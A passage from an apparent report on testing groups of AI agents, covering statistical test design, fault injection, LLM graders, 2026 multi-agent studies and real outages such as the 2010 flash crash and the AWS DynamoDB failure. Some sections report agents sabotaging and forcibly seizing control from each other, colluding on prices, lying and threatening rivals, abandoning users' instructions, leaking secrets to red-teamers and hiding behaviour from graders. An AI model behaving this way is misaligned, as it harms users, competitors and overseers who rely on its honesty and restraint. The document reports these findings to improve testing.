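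Language-model agents also vary from run to run. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues distinguish capability (success under given conditions) from reliability (consistent success across repeated trials). A group of agents that completes a task 90 per cent of the time will usually succeed in a demonstration, but it has only a 43 per cent chance of succeeding eight times in a row.

The formula assumes that the failure rate p stays the same, so 299 clean runs support a claim only about the configuration that produced them. If a supplier replaces the model behind one agent, the failure rate may change. The owner can then rely on the old runs only if there is reason to believe that the replacement makes no difference, such as a proof that covers any model.

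Owners do not always need 299 runs for every configuration. If they know how often each one occurs in use, they can choose configurations at random in those proportions, and 299 clean runs in total will put an upper limit of 1 per cent on the average failure rate. This average can hide a configuration that always fails. If it occurs only once in 1,000 runs, it has a 74 per cent chance of never appearing in the 299. In an open system, nobody knows which configurations will occur or how often.

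Cost can limit testing long before time does. For a swarm that uses 27 million tokens (the fragments of text that language models process) in each run, 299 runs would take about 8 billion tokens and cost about $16,000, at an assumed price of $2 per million. Enough runs to reduce the limit on the failure rate to 0.1 per cent would cost about $160,000, and enough to reduce it to one in a million would cost about $160 million.

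### Getting more from each run

Engineers can learn more from a limited number of runs if they choose the conditions deliberately. But they then can't convert 299 runs without a failure directly into a failure rate for normal use.

Knowing how a component works can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. *Complete Agent-driven Model-based Testing for Autonomous Systems* (Eder, Huang and Peleska, 2021) gives the example of a module in a driverless freight train that responds to obstacles. If the train is moving, the module should brake, and if it has stopped, the module should keep the acceleration at zero. The module should respond the same way to every speed above zero, so testers can use one speed to represent them all.

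Eder and colleagues calculated that three tests, each with two or three speed readings, would expose any departure from this behaviour. This holds only if the code treats all speeds above zero alike and has no more internal states than the engineers assumed. Eder and colleagues consider complete testing impractical for a whole system because its model is too large. Such testing is also hard to apply to a language model. Reid and colleagues note that small changes in wording can alter a language model's response, so one prompt cannot safely represent others with the same meaning.

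Covering arrays are lists of tests that include every combination of a few settings without including every combination of all of them. Suppose a warehouse owner wants to test old and new robot software, a strong and a weak network, and a quiet and a busy floor. There are eight combinations, but four runs include every pair of settings:

| Run | Software | Network | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old | Strong | Quiet |
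| 2 | Old | Weak | Busy |
| 3 | New | Strong | Busy |
| 4 | New | Weak | Quiet |

The saving grows quickly with the number of settings. Ten settings of two options each have 1,024 combinations, but six runs can cover every pair and twelve can cover every group of three. The method works well if most faults depend on only two or three settings. The four runs above would miss a fault that occurs only with new software, a weak network and a busy floor. They could also miss an intermittent fault, so a group of language-model agents would need repeated runs of each row.

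A guided search uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next ones. For example, testers might record how close two robots came as well as whether they collided. If a delayed message reduced the smallest gap from two metres to half a metre, the search would try longer delays or add another robot nearby. Eder and colleagues propose a related approach for whole systems, in which a coordinating program tracks what the tests have covered and steers those still running towards untested situations. A guided search can find a rare failure and the conditions that caused it, but it does not measure how often the failure will occur in use. If it finds no failures, it may have missed the situations that cause them.

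Importance sampling can recover the failure rate. Suppose the robots' network fails in one run in 1,000, and the robots block the corridor in 20 per cent of those runs. The true failure rate is then one in 5,000, so ordinary testing would take about 5,000 runs, on average, to produce one blockage. Engineers could instead disable the network in 500 of 1,000 test runs and expect about 100 blockages, or one in every 10 runs. Because this makes network failures 500 times too common, they would divide that rate by 500, which gives an estimate of one in 5,000.

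The estimate depends on knowing how often the network fails. If it fails in one run in 100, the true rate of blockages is ten times higher than the estimate. Even if none of the other 500 runs, in which the network worked, ended in failure, the failure rate under those conditions could still be as high as about 0.6 per cent, which is 30 times the rate the engineers estimated for network failures. Importance sampling is therefore an efficient way to measure a known danger, but it does little to reduce uncertainty about unknown ones.

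Fault injection means deliberately causing a fault to see how the system responds. In the freight train, Eder and colleagues would alter the position sensor's signals so that the controller receives wrong or uncertain positions whenever testers want. In a group of agents, the connections between them are a natural place to inject faults, since testers can delay a message, deliver it twice, remove a field or replace current data with an old copy. For example, removing the departure city from the Sydney travel request would have shown whether the booking agent asked for it or guessed.

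The number of connections depends on the design. If each of 100 agents can send messages to every other, there are 9,900 one-way connections, and trying four faults on each takes 39,600 runs. If 99 agents communicate only through the hundredth, there are 198 connections, and the same tests take 792 runs. These tests show how the group responds to a particular fault, but not how often that fault will happen.

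Finally, engineers can test in increasingly realistic stages, as Reid and colleagues recommend, and use the formula to help set the size of each stage. After 300 pilot jobs without a failure, the owner can be reasonably confident that the failure rate is at most 1 per cent, so the next 1,000 similar jobs should cause no more than about ten failures on average. The larger trial is reasonable if each failure is a mistaken refund and the owner can afford ten of them, but not if a failure could kill someone.

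Testing in stages also reveals errors in earlier tests, as it did when Seshadri and others compared simulated customers with real ones. For trains and other vehicles, Eder and colleagues propose running most tests on simulated hardware and a smaller set on the real vehicle. For the most critical uses, the tests on the real vehicle would cover every normal step in the models of the individual modules. Eder and colleagues had not yet tried this on a complete system.

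### Deciding that a run passed

All these methods work only if someone can recognise a failure. A collision between robots is easy to detect, but a software agent booking travel may complete every step and still book a ticket from the wrong airport. Software engineers use the term "test oracle" for whatever they use to judge the result of a test. Butler and Finelli observed that, even for conventional software, applying the oracle can take longer than running the test.

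Engineers can check the freight-train module's output against a model of the correct behaviour, but a negotiation between purchasing agents has no single correct transcript. Testers can still check fixed limits, such as the maximum price. They can also repeat a run with a change that should not matter, such as a different customer name, and see whether the outcome changes. This detects some faults without a known right answer, but a group of agents that makes the same mistake both times will pass.

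Companies may use another language model as the judge when people cannot read every run, but the judge's mistakes affect the calculation. If it detects only half of all failures, 299 straight passes support an upper bound of about 2 per cent on the true failure rate, not 1 per cent. If it also wrongly rejects 2 per cent of good runs, even a perfect group of agents has only about a 0.2 per cent chance of 299 straight passes, so people will have to review the rejected runs.

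Published research gives testers limited help in choosing a method. *Testing, Validation, and Verification of Robotic and Autonomous Systems* (Araujo, Mousavi and Varshosaz, 2022) screened 10,735 studies and analysed 195. Many of the 195 had no rigorous measure of how efficient a method was, how well it found faults or whether it tested enough. Most of the others used general measures, such as the time a check took or the number of failures found, which does not show how many remain.

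The review also found very little evidence that industry used these methods, and a lack of shared benchmarks for different kinds of autonomous system. A warehouse owner deciding between covering arrays and guided search would therefore have found few comparisons on realistic systems. Some of these gaps may have narrowed since 2022.

Even the number of crashes depends on what counts as one. Federal rules require Waymo to report any physical contact, and Infobae reports a total of 797 crashes over six months. Waymo's full record to June 2026 contains only about three crashes in its category of serious injury or death. For the insurers' study, researchers read descriptions of crashes to decide which ones a human driver would probably have reported to the police. They warned that this method cannot keep up as fleets grow.

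## What do tests of whole groups of AI agents show?

The most direct way to learn how a group of agents behaves is to run the whole group and record what happens. This is fairly easy with language-model agents, because a tester can start dozens of copies of one model, give each a computer and a task, and leave them to work for hours. Several teams published such tests in 2026. Newer models did much better on some of them, but groups still failed in ways that a test of one agent could not have revealed. Groups also sometimes behaved poorly along the way in ways that a good final result did not show.

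Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (13 August 2026) describes about ten experiments on the company's Claude models. The oldest were Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and the newer ones included Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5.

### Sharing the work

In one experiment, 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. Each had its own virtual machine and the same instructions, and all could post on a shared forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. The group found 266 flaws with Mythos Preview, using 27 million tokens, and 41 with Opus 4.8. For comparison, Anthropic ran Mythos Preview agents independently, each on an assigned part of the code. They found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens.

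The cooperating group found about ten flaws per million tokens, compared with about three for the independent agents, but the group also searched more of the code. The independent agents had instructions to search only the core directories of each project, and roughly half of the group's 266 flaws were elsewhere. In the core code alone, the group found about five per million tokens, which Anthropic considers comparable to the independent agents' rate. Because the independent agents found only 21 flaws, the remaining difference could be chance.

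Both methods found 12 of the flaws, but the group missed nine others that the independent agents found, even though it used four times as many tokens. The group's agents searched where they expected to find flaws most easily, and some built tools or specialised in one type of flaw. This approach works well for finding many flaws, but it doesn't ensure that every part of the code is checked.

Software development is harder to share among agents than a search for flaws, because each change can conflict with others, while a flaw that one agent misses does not spoil another agent's work. Anthropic therefore asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours, using a forum and a shared code repository. To change the shared code, an agent opened a pull request, which is a proposal that someone must merge before it takes effect.

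In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents opened 876 and 980 pull requests, respectively, but merged few of them. Many conflicted with each other, and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of theirs, largely because they mostly worked on separate files, with the typical agent writing nearly all of each file it worked on. Only Sonnet 5 agents both merged most of their changes and regularly worked on the same files. Counting only merged changes would have missed this difference.

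The games were bad whichever model built them. They didn't run at a speed people could play, and their interfaces were baffling. Assigning the agents to specialised teams or appointing one as chief executive made little difference. Newer models coordinated better but had not yet produced better games.

### The same choice at the same time

In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents using the same model started work together. Eighteen gave the same name to the branch they created, a separate line of development within the shared code. When Anthropic asked agents to write short stories on any subject, several in different runs chose the title "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another group, each agent could build anything impressive, and more than half chose either a compiler or a program that draws images by simulating rays of light. Agents with similar projects ran into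 similar problems, even though they could have warned each other.

Unlike identical titles, identical demands on a shared resource can do harm. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote background programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, about one per 20,000 requests. An agent tested alone might have used the same program to get its jobs through quickly without inconveniencing anyone.

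Anthropic suggests that a forum where agents agree on conventions could prevent some of these failures, depending on the model and its instructions. But communication can also make matters worse, as it did in a pricing game with three to eight sellers. The sellers all paid the same wholesale price, and each was told to maximise its own profit. If customers buy from the cheapest seller, each seller can gain by slightly undercutting the others, which should push prices down towards cost. But when the sellers could communicate privately, they began colluding almost immediately and agreed on minimum prices by the third round.

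Even when the agents had no private channel, they read a public listings board and matched one another's prices to the penny. Anthropic counts this as collusion too. Matching prices alone would be weak evidence of collusion, since fierce competition also leads to identical prices. But competition should bring those prices close to the wholesale price.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result for buyers. When the instructions encouraged collusion, some models colluded in almost every market and others consistently refused. No model colluded without encouragement. Collusion therefore seems to depend on the model, its instructions and perhaps its role in the market, so a company could not predict its own agents' behaviour from either study.

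Anthropic does not compare older and newer models on these tests of conformity and collusion, and the tests provide no evidence that newer models make more varied choices.

### Whom to believe

Agents in a group have to decide how much to trust one another. Anthropic tested this with an agent that made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable. The scouts' reports overlapped, so lies eventually contradicted honest reports. As Anthropic raised this rate, Mythos 5's accuracy in choosing routes stayed near 85 per cent, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 per cent. Newer models also did better in the other scenarios.

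A second experiment tested whether agents would listen to a colleague who knew something important. Groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two properties, and then voted. The facts all four knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also held facts of its own, and these should have decided the matter. A single agent with all the facts chose the better option almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents gave the better option a majority in about 85 per cent of 400 trials, but groups using other models did so in only 17 to 36 per cent.

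These lower scores are no better than chance. If all four agents voted by tossing coins, the better option would win at least three votes in 31 per cent of trials. With most of the models, the group had enough information between its agents to answer correctly, but discussion did not bring the decisive facts together.

Making agents more suspicious would make them harder to deceive, but also more likely to dismiss the one colleague with decisive evidence. Anthropic points out that people use reputations, courts and peer review, as well as their own judgement, to decide whom to believe, but agents have few equivalents of these institutions.

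### Conflicting instructions

The most alarming behaviour occurred when agents had incompatible goals. Anthropic asked three copies of the same model to rewrite a program on a shared machine, each in a different programming language. The copies started with no information about each other. They had four hours, and the researchers repeated the experiment 120 times with each model.

Whichever model they used, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage one another's work, block one another's access and disguise their actions. The researchers recorded whether each conflict ended by force, with all but one agent giving up, in a truce, or not at all.

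Most of the conflicts between Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 agents ended by force or were still unresolved after four hours. Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 agents usually reached some kind of settlement within two hours. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of the conflicts ended in a truce.

The final outcome makes the Mythos models look more peaceful than they were. In some of their runs, one agent took control by force, then restored the others' access and negotiated. A company whose service went down during the takeover would still have been harmed. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily more cooperative and can take forceful action sooner.

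Even when agents settle a conflict, users may not get what they asked for. Several groups of Mythos 5 agents held a contest to find out which programming language made the program run best. In one contest, the agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The other two agents accepted defeat and abandoned their users' instructions. No user had authorised a contest, and it would have been better to ask a person to choose, as agents did in many of the other successful runs.

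### Agents with different owners

Shekkizhar and colleagues studied agents that work for different people or organisations, whereas the agents in the experiments above could all have belonged to one company. They recorded more than 2,500 runs across 488 scenarios. Some scenarios involved legal teams with a common goal, and others involved buyers and sellers with opposing interests. Each agent ran on an isolated system with its own documents, tools and private instructions. The models included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6.

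The agents could look up one another at any time, but whether they made contact depended mostly on how the researchers had worded the task. They usually asked for documents that another agent held if the task named them, but otherwise often worked without them. One agent reported that it had not received an expert's statement in an antitrust case, although it had never contacted the agent that had the statement.

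No agent in any run went back to an original source to check another agent's factual claim, although some repeated calculations. Mythos 5 had been fairly good at spotting lies in Anthropic's test, but the contradictory reports arrived automatically in that test, whereas agents in these runs had to decide to look for evidence. Some agents noticed contradictions but did nothing useful about them. For example, a shopping agent saw that a warehouse had stock of an item the merchant claimed would take 18 days to replace, but still gave up on buying it.

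Checks happened reliably only when the system enforced them, for instance by comparing two sets of results and rejecting a mismatch. Market rules could also limit the effects of bad conduct. In sealed-bid auctions won by the highest authorised bid, deceptive buyers still lost to honest ones who bid more.

The study also shows why group tests should record more than the final result. In a dispute over a broken service agreement, agents for the customer and the vendor both filed a settlement of $24,000, which passed all ten outcome checks. But the vendor's agent had revealed confidential information about the cause of the fault, and the agent scored 4 out of 10 for conduct. In contract negotiations, 73 of 175 valid agreements could have been improved for one side without harming the other.

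In the study by Shekkizhar and colleagues, language-model agents did much of the tagging and people checked the most important results, so some failures may have escaped notice. The researchers also ran each model with software suited to it, such as Claude models with Claude Code, so they cannot fully separate the model's effects from the software's. They therefore make claims about which failures occur, not how often they occur with each model.

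### Six agents and twenty researchers

For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues invited people to cause trouble instead of using fixed scenarios. In February 2026 they set up six agents with OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to tools and messaging services. Four agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had a virtual machine, permanent storage, an email account and access to the chat service Discord, and could run commands and rewrite its own instructions.

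Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to find weaknesses and identified at least ten significant security breaches. One agent refused to reveal a social security number when asked directly, but later disclosed the entire email containing it. Another gave a stranger details of 124 emails after he claimed to be in a hurry. An agent that had promised to keep a secret destroyed its own email setup and reported that the secret was gone, although the message was still on the mail provider's server.

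Many attacks failed. One agent refused all 14 versions of an attempt to pass it false system commands, and others refused to forge an email or alter stored records. Another agent recognised an impostor who had copied its owner's display name, because the account number was different. But when the impostor opened a new private channel, the agent accepted the false identity and deleted its memory files on request.

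Most of the case studies involve one agent and the people who misled it, but a few depend on contact between agents. Two agents told to answer each other's messages did so for about an hour before they stopped. A researcher persuaded another agent to follow rules that the researcher could secretly edit, and the agent shared them with other agents without being asked.

In another case, two agents rejected an email claiming that their owner's accounts had been stolen. They confirmed their decision by asking the owner on Discord, one of the accounts the email said was stolen, and then treated each other's agreement as further evidence. They were right to reject the email, but their check would not have exposed a real thief. Agents also benefited from contact with each other, such as when one helped another work out how to download research papers.

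Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate failure rates. They chose their own attacks, reworded them after refusals and did not document every unsuccessful attempt, so the share of attempts that succeeded is unknown. The agents also had more freedom and more users than OpenClaw's security advice recommends, and people started most of the agents' actions. The study is good evidence that these failures can happen under such conditions, but it cannot show how common they would be in a company that restricted its agents, or how an autonomous group would behave if nobody prompted it.

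### Naming and counting failures

Testers need common categories to compare failures across systems. Cemri and others (2025) provide a widely used set. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), it divides failures in 1,642 recorded runs from seven agent frameworks into 14 types. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) describes three broader groups of these types. System design failures include agents that violate their roles or have no rule for stopping. Failures between agents include ignoring another agent's input, and verification failures include missing or incorrect checks of the result.

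*From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes an earlier, smaller version of the work, in which expert annotators studied five frameworks on 150 tasks. A language model labelled the runs in the larger collection, and *AgenTracer* (2025) counts only 200 failures that people annotated by hand.

The quality of the collection therefore depends on how well the language model's labels match those of experts. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) gives the original figures as 94 per cent accuracy and a Cohen's kappa of 0.77. Kappa adjusts agreement for chance:

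κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If pₒ is 0.94, a kappa of 0.77 implies that pₑ is about 0.74. Chance agreement can be this high because most types of failure are absent from most runs, so two raters who nearly always answer "absent" will usually agree. The model's agreement was about three-quarters of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

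This is good enough to identify common problems but less reliable for diagnosing a particular run. If the 94 per cent applies to each of the 14 labels separately and errors are independent, all 14 would be correct in only about 42 per cent of runs.

Comparisons between systems can also mislead because, as *Ask Your Advisor* notes, several types of failure can occur only if agents communicate. A system whose agents rarely exchange messages will therefore appear to have fewer of these failures. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applied the same failure categories to three failures by groups estimating probabilities and found that one did not fit neatly into any category. The paper also suggests that designers may be able to predict a group's likely failures from its configuration, which would be more useful than naming them afterwards.

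Cemri and others, quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), argued that better models alone would not remove all these failures and that agents also need to be well organised. Anthropic's results support this only in part. Changing the model raised the share of correct group decisions from at most 36 per cent to about 85 per cent, while reorganising the game-building agents achieved very little. But groups of Mythos 5 agents still performed worse than one agent with all the facts.

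Newer tests examine more specific problems. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) uses puzzles that agents must solve together, such as crosswords and mazes, and sorts the failures into 16 themes. One theme, with 109 descriptions, covers agents that moved without confirming the layout. Four experts labelled examples so that the researchers could measure agreement between people. Such collections are often small, and *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) compares several, including one with 148 runs and another with 307.

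### When AI grades AI

Many group tests use language models as graders. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for groups of agents, reports that faulty runs often finish without an error message, so a grader may be the only way to detect them. Its developers also gave three additional models the groups' final answers and the correct ones. The models sometimes disagreed about the type of failure, even though they had the same information and definitions.

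Disagreement at least shows the tester that something is wrong. The problem is worse if the graders share the agents' mistakes or, as Reid and colleagues also warn, approve the agents' output too readily. If developers also train agents on a grader's scores, the agents may learn to exploit its weaknesses. Anderson adds that another AI grader would not remove this incentive as long as the bad behaviour still earns a high reward, because the agents could learn to hide it better.

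Testers can measure a grader's reliability by planting known faults, but a grader that finds 90 of 100 planted faults may find a smaller share of real ones. If the grader uses the same model as the agents, the agents have probably already corrected the mistakes that the model can detect, so the remaining mistakes are more likely to be ones the grader will miss.

Checking facts directly is safer where possible. Shekkizhar and colleagues compared agents' claims with system logs, which could show whether an agent had really opened a document. Anthropic counted votes, merged changes and accepted jobs without a grader. Its total of 266 security flaws is less certain because an AI arbiter decided which reports were valid.

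### How far the results apply

Anthropic's groups consisted of nearly identical agents, often with the same instructions and no previous experience. The company expects agents in real use to behave less alike, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude models. Its experiments probably overstate how often agents in a mixed group would make the same choice. They are more relevant to a company that runs many copies of one model, which is easy to set up.

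Mixing models does not guarantee independence, however. Reid and colleagues describe AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025 OpenAI's model o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked a Claude agent to look it up. The Claude agent created an empty file with a suitable name, which other agents took as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, even though people repeatedly told them it wasn't real.

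Artificial tasks add to the validity gap between tests and use. Repeating the programming-language dispute 120 times shows fairly precisely how the agents behave in that dispute, but it cannot show how they would behave in a dispute about a budget. The scenario does have some connection to practice, because Anthropic based it on behaviour it had seen in a real deployment.

Testers also have to isolate runs from one another. Anderson reports that copies of Mythos 5 in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute used public code repositories to coordinate across runs, and that OpenAI's agents coordinated through unintended channels when they attacked the company Hugging Face. If agents in one run can influence another, a tester cannot treat 299 clean runs as independent.

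Developers publish few group tests when they release models. They normally describe a model's abilities and safety tests in a report called a system card. As of 26 August 2026, Anderson had found only two group tests in these reports. One was a set of basic tests of what groups could do, in the card for Claude Opus 5. The other was Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses.

In the group test Vending Bench Arena, Claude models lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. These models had received business training and training to resist hostile agents. According to Anderson, the behaviour disappeared when the developer left that training out of Opus 4.8. He also cites Shen and others, who found that organisations of agents often behaved less ethically than the same model did alone. A system card based only on tests of single agents could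 miss both effects.

### Testing with other organisations

Reid and colleagues recommend joint evaluation for federated markets, which no single firm can test as a whole. Firms would run their agents together for long periods in a shared sandbox that resembled the real market, and share the measurements. The market's rules could make taking part a condition of entry. Joint evaluation would be particularly useful for finding collusion and deceptive bargaining, which depend on agents having genuinely different interests.

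A shared sandbox would also be simpler than separate tests between firms, since ten firms would need 45 agreements to test every pair.

Secrecy is a serious obstacle. To judge whether a purchasing agent served its owner well, an evaluator needs to know the highest price the agent was allowed to pay, which suppliers would also like to know. Shekkizhar and colleagues could compare every agent's conduct with its private instructions because they controlled the whole experiment. Firms could enter invented price limits, but the test would be less realistic. They could also give the real limits to an independent evaluator, if they could agree on one they all trusted.

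Shared tests also face practical problems. Reid and colleagues note that suppliers use different technical standards, and that no institution is clearly responsible for making their systems for identifying agents work together. Firms need a way to register and enter their own agents in a shared test, but existing methods tend to assume that one tester can assemble everything. Firms may also be reluctant to share the results, since concern for their reputations already discourages them from reporting failures.

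Without a joint test, a firm has to test its agent against imitations of the other agents. Reid and colleagues suggest these could include copies of the firm's own agent, but copies may settle on the same strategy as quickly as the sellers in the pricing game did. A negotiating agent that always reaches a deal with its own copy could still do badly against a rival's agent that bargains differently.

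## How have systems of interacting agents failed in use?

Sandbox trials leave out real customers, rivals and infrastructure, so failures in use can reveal problems that the trials miss. Four failures are especially well documented because regulators or the companies involved published detailed accounts. One occurred on the US financial markets in 2010, two at Amazon Web Services during a single outage in 2025, and one at OpenAI in July 2026. Only the OpenAI case involved language models. The other three involved much simpler programs, some of which Leahy and colleagues would probably call automated rather than autonomous, but each program still changed the conditions that others in the same system had to respond to.

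### The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company set out to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures contracts that track the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The company used a program that was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The buyers included the programs of high-frequency traders, which buy and resell very rapidly and avoid holding many contracts. Arbitrage firms linked the futures and stock markets by buying in one and selling in the other when prices differed.

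The markets had several layers of protection. The Chicago futures exchange could pause trading automatically to stop a cascade of falling prices, many firms had built pauses into their own programs, and circuit breakers covered all the stock exchanges. The seller had also made a sale this large before. That time it combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts, compared with 20 minutes for the sale on 6 May.

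*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the US market regulators CFTC and SEC, explains what happened, and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) gives an edited summary. High-frequency traders probably bought the first contracts from the selling program and built up a net holding of about 3,300. Between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m. they sold about 2,000 to reduce their risk, while trading nearly 140,000 contracts in total. The program responded to the higher volume by selling faster, and the price fell further.

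By then, high volume no longer meant plenty of buyers. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, largely with one another, but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. A program with a target of 9 per cent of volume could respond to those trades by selling about 2,400 more contracts. At 2:45:28 the exchange's safeguard stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds, after which the price steadied and began to rise.

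A second crisis was starting in individual stocks. The sudden fall had caused many firms' systems to pause trading automatically, which gave their staff time to assess the danger. Some firms then offered to trade less, and a significant number withdrew from the market. With hardly any buyers left, some sell orders matched "stub quotes", offers at absurd prices that firms post to meet a duty to quote at all times. Some trades went through at a penny a share and others at $100,000.

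Major indices, already down more than 4 per cent, lost another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes before recovering most of that further loss. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those at 2:40 p.m. The regulators' staffs concluded that a large automated sale that ignores price can trigger extreme price movements in a stressed market. They also said that one firm's withdrawal from the market may do little harm, but that many firms withdrawing at once can cause a crisis.

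The press widely identified the seller as Waddell & Reed. According to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, the company replied that its trades were only 1 per cent of the day's volume and that the market normally absorbed such trades easily. But the whole day's volume is a poor comparison. As prices fell between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., investors trading for longer-term reasons sold about 30,000 more contracts than they bought, and the program alone sold about 35,000. Without the program's sales, there would have been no excess if everyone else had behaved the same way, but they might not have, since the falling price probably attracted some of the buyers.

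*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) studied records of individual trades from 3 to 6 May. It found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last contracts available at each price before slower traders could. According to slides for the paper, these traders behaved on 6 May much as they had on the previous three days. The study supports the regulators' account but does not independently confirm it, because the regulators partly based their description of the trigger on an early version of the paper.

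In the regulators' account, arbitrage firms carried the selling pressure from futures into stocks. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in a paper also called *The Flash Crash*, instead found "suggestive evidence" that arbitrage between markets broke down, leaving a large seller dependent on the buyers in a single market. According to an article in INSEAD Knowledge, the stocks whose prices first stopped matching across exchanges were also the first to crash. The US government later alleged that deceptive orders from a trader called Navinder Sarao had contributed to the crash, but this is also disputed. CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010), in his statement *Crash Cart*, concluded that there was "no one culprit".

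Whichever explanation is right, the seller could have discovered that its program might sell faster as the market deteriorated. Replaying old trading data would have missed this, because recorded volume can't rise in response to a new program's sales. A simulation with simple high-frequency traders might have revealed it, as might a hazard analysis of what would happen if volume rose while prices fell. The second crisis would have been harder to predict because it depended on many firms' private settings for when to pause trading. In testimony for the futures exchange's owner, Duffy (2010) maintained that its markets had functioned properly that day. Even if all the exchange's systems did function properly, the wider market could still have been vulnerable to a crash.

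### Amazon's empty address record

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies. Many of its services in Northern Virginia depend on a database called DynamoDB. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes the programs that kept the database's network addresses up to date. A planner regularly produced a plan listing the machines that should receive traffic. Three "enactors", each in a separate zone, looked for new plans and applied them to the address records. AWS used three so that updates could continue if one failed.

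AWS had designed the system for enactors working at the same time. Each update replaced an entire entry in one operation, so two plans could not be mixed. Before applying a plan, an enactor also checked that the plan was newer than the last one applied.

Late on 19 October 2025, one enactor passed this check but took unusually long to work through its list of addresses. Meanwhile, the planner issued many newer plans. A second enactor applied one of these and began deleting plans that were much older. Just then, the slow enactor wrote its old plan over the new one. The second enactor deleted that old plan, which was now in use, and this emptied the address record for DynamoDB. The deletion also left every enactor unable to apply another plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand.

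New connections to DynamoDB failed for nearly three hours. Customers could not start new virtual machines, and some could not sign in. heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025) reports that the outage also affected Amazon's video and music streaming and disabled the messaging service Signal for hours. AWS's support centre moved to another region as designed, but a subsystem there returned invalid account data. The designers had prepared for no response from this subsystem but not for a wrong one, so the support centre locked out legitimate customers.

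AWS traced the outage to a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on the order in which programs happen to act. AWS switched off the planner and enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault.

Model checking is well suited to finding faults of this kind. A model with a planner and two enactors would need only five steps to reach the failure: the first enactor checks its plan, the planner issues newer ones, the second enactor applies the newest, the first applies its old plan, and the second deletes that plan. Engineers would check the model against the requirement that no enactor ever deletes the plan in use. They would need to simplify the model carefully, because the real clean-up deleted only plans that were many generations old. A model with just two or three plans would miss the fault unless it let enactors delete any plan older than the newest.

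The slow enactor made the same kind of mistake as the flight agent in Khan's example, which booked a date the user had since changed. Checking the plan again just before each update would make the fault less likely. Ruling it out would require making the check and the update a single indivisible operation. Ordinary tests would rarely produce the delay that triggers the fault, but fault injection could, by slowing one enactor.

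### A recovery that made things worse

Engineers restored the address record at 2:25 a.m., but parts of AWS did not recover until the afternoon. Two failures involving other programs had started to obstruct the recovery, and each would have been serious on its own.

One of these programs manages the physical servers that host customers' virtual machines. It holds a temporary lease on each server and renews it every few minutes. AWS can start a new virtual machine only on a server with a current lease. Another program sends network settings to new machines. A third checks the load balancers, which spread traffic between machines, and takes any unhealthy load balancer out of service.

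AWS already tested its systems at large scale, but it had no established procedure for the state the lease manager reached that night. It later announced additional tests of the manager's recovery.

The lease manager relied on DynamoDB, so leases gradually expired while the database was unavailable. When the database returned, the manager tried to renew a very large number of them. The renewals took so long that they timed out, and the retries created more work. Suppose a manager can complete 100 renewals a minute, divides its capacity equally among all waiting requests, and abandons any that take more than ten minutes. With 500 waiting, all of them finish in five minutes. With 5,000, each would take 50 minutes, so they all time out and none is completed. AWS's engineers eventually reduced the incoming work and restarted some of the manager's computers, which cleared the queues.

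The delay had also created a backlog of network settings. New machines went into service before their settings arrived, so they failed health checks even though they were working. Once the settings arrived, the machines passed and returned to service. This switching put more load on the health checker, which slowed down and triggered an automatic procedure that removed more working capacity. Engineers turned this procedure off at 9:36 a.m.

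New virtual machines failed to start or had connection problems until 1:50 p.m., although machines running before the outage continued to work. AWS said it would limit how much capacity a load balancer could remove at once and restrict new work in its network-settings system when the queue grew too long.

Fault injection could have revealed the lease problem, but only with a long interruption and a large enough test system. A brief interruption would have let few leases expire, and a small system might have renewed them all in time. Testers would have needed to disconnect the database for hours, restore it, and see whether the servers recovered. A simulation would have been a cheaper way to test this, but it would have had to include the time limits and the retries.

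### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

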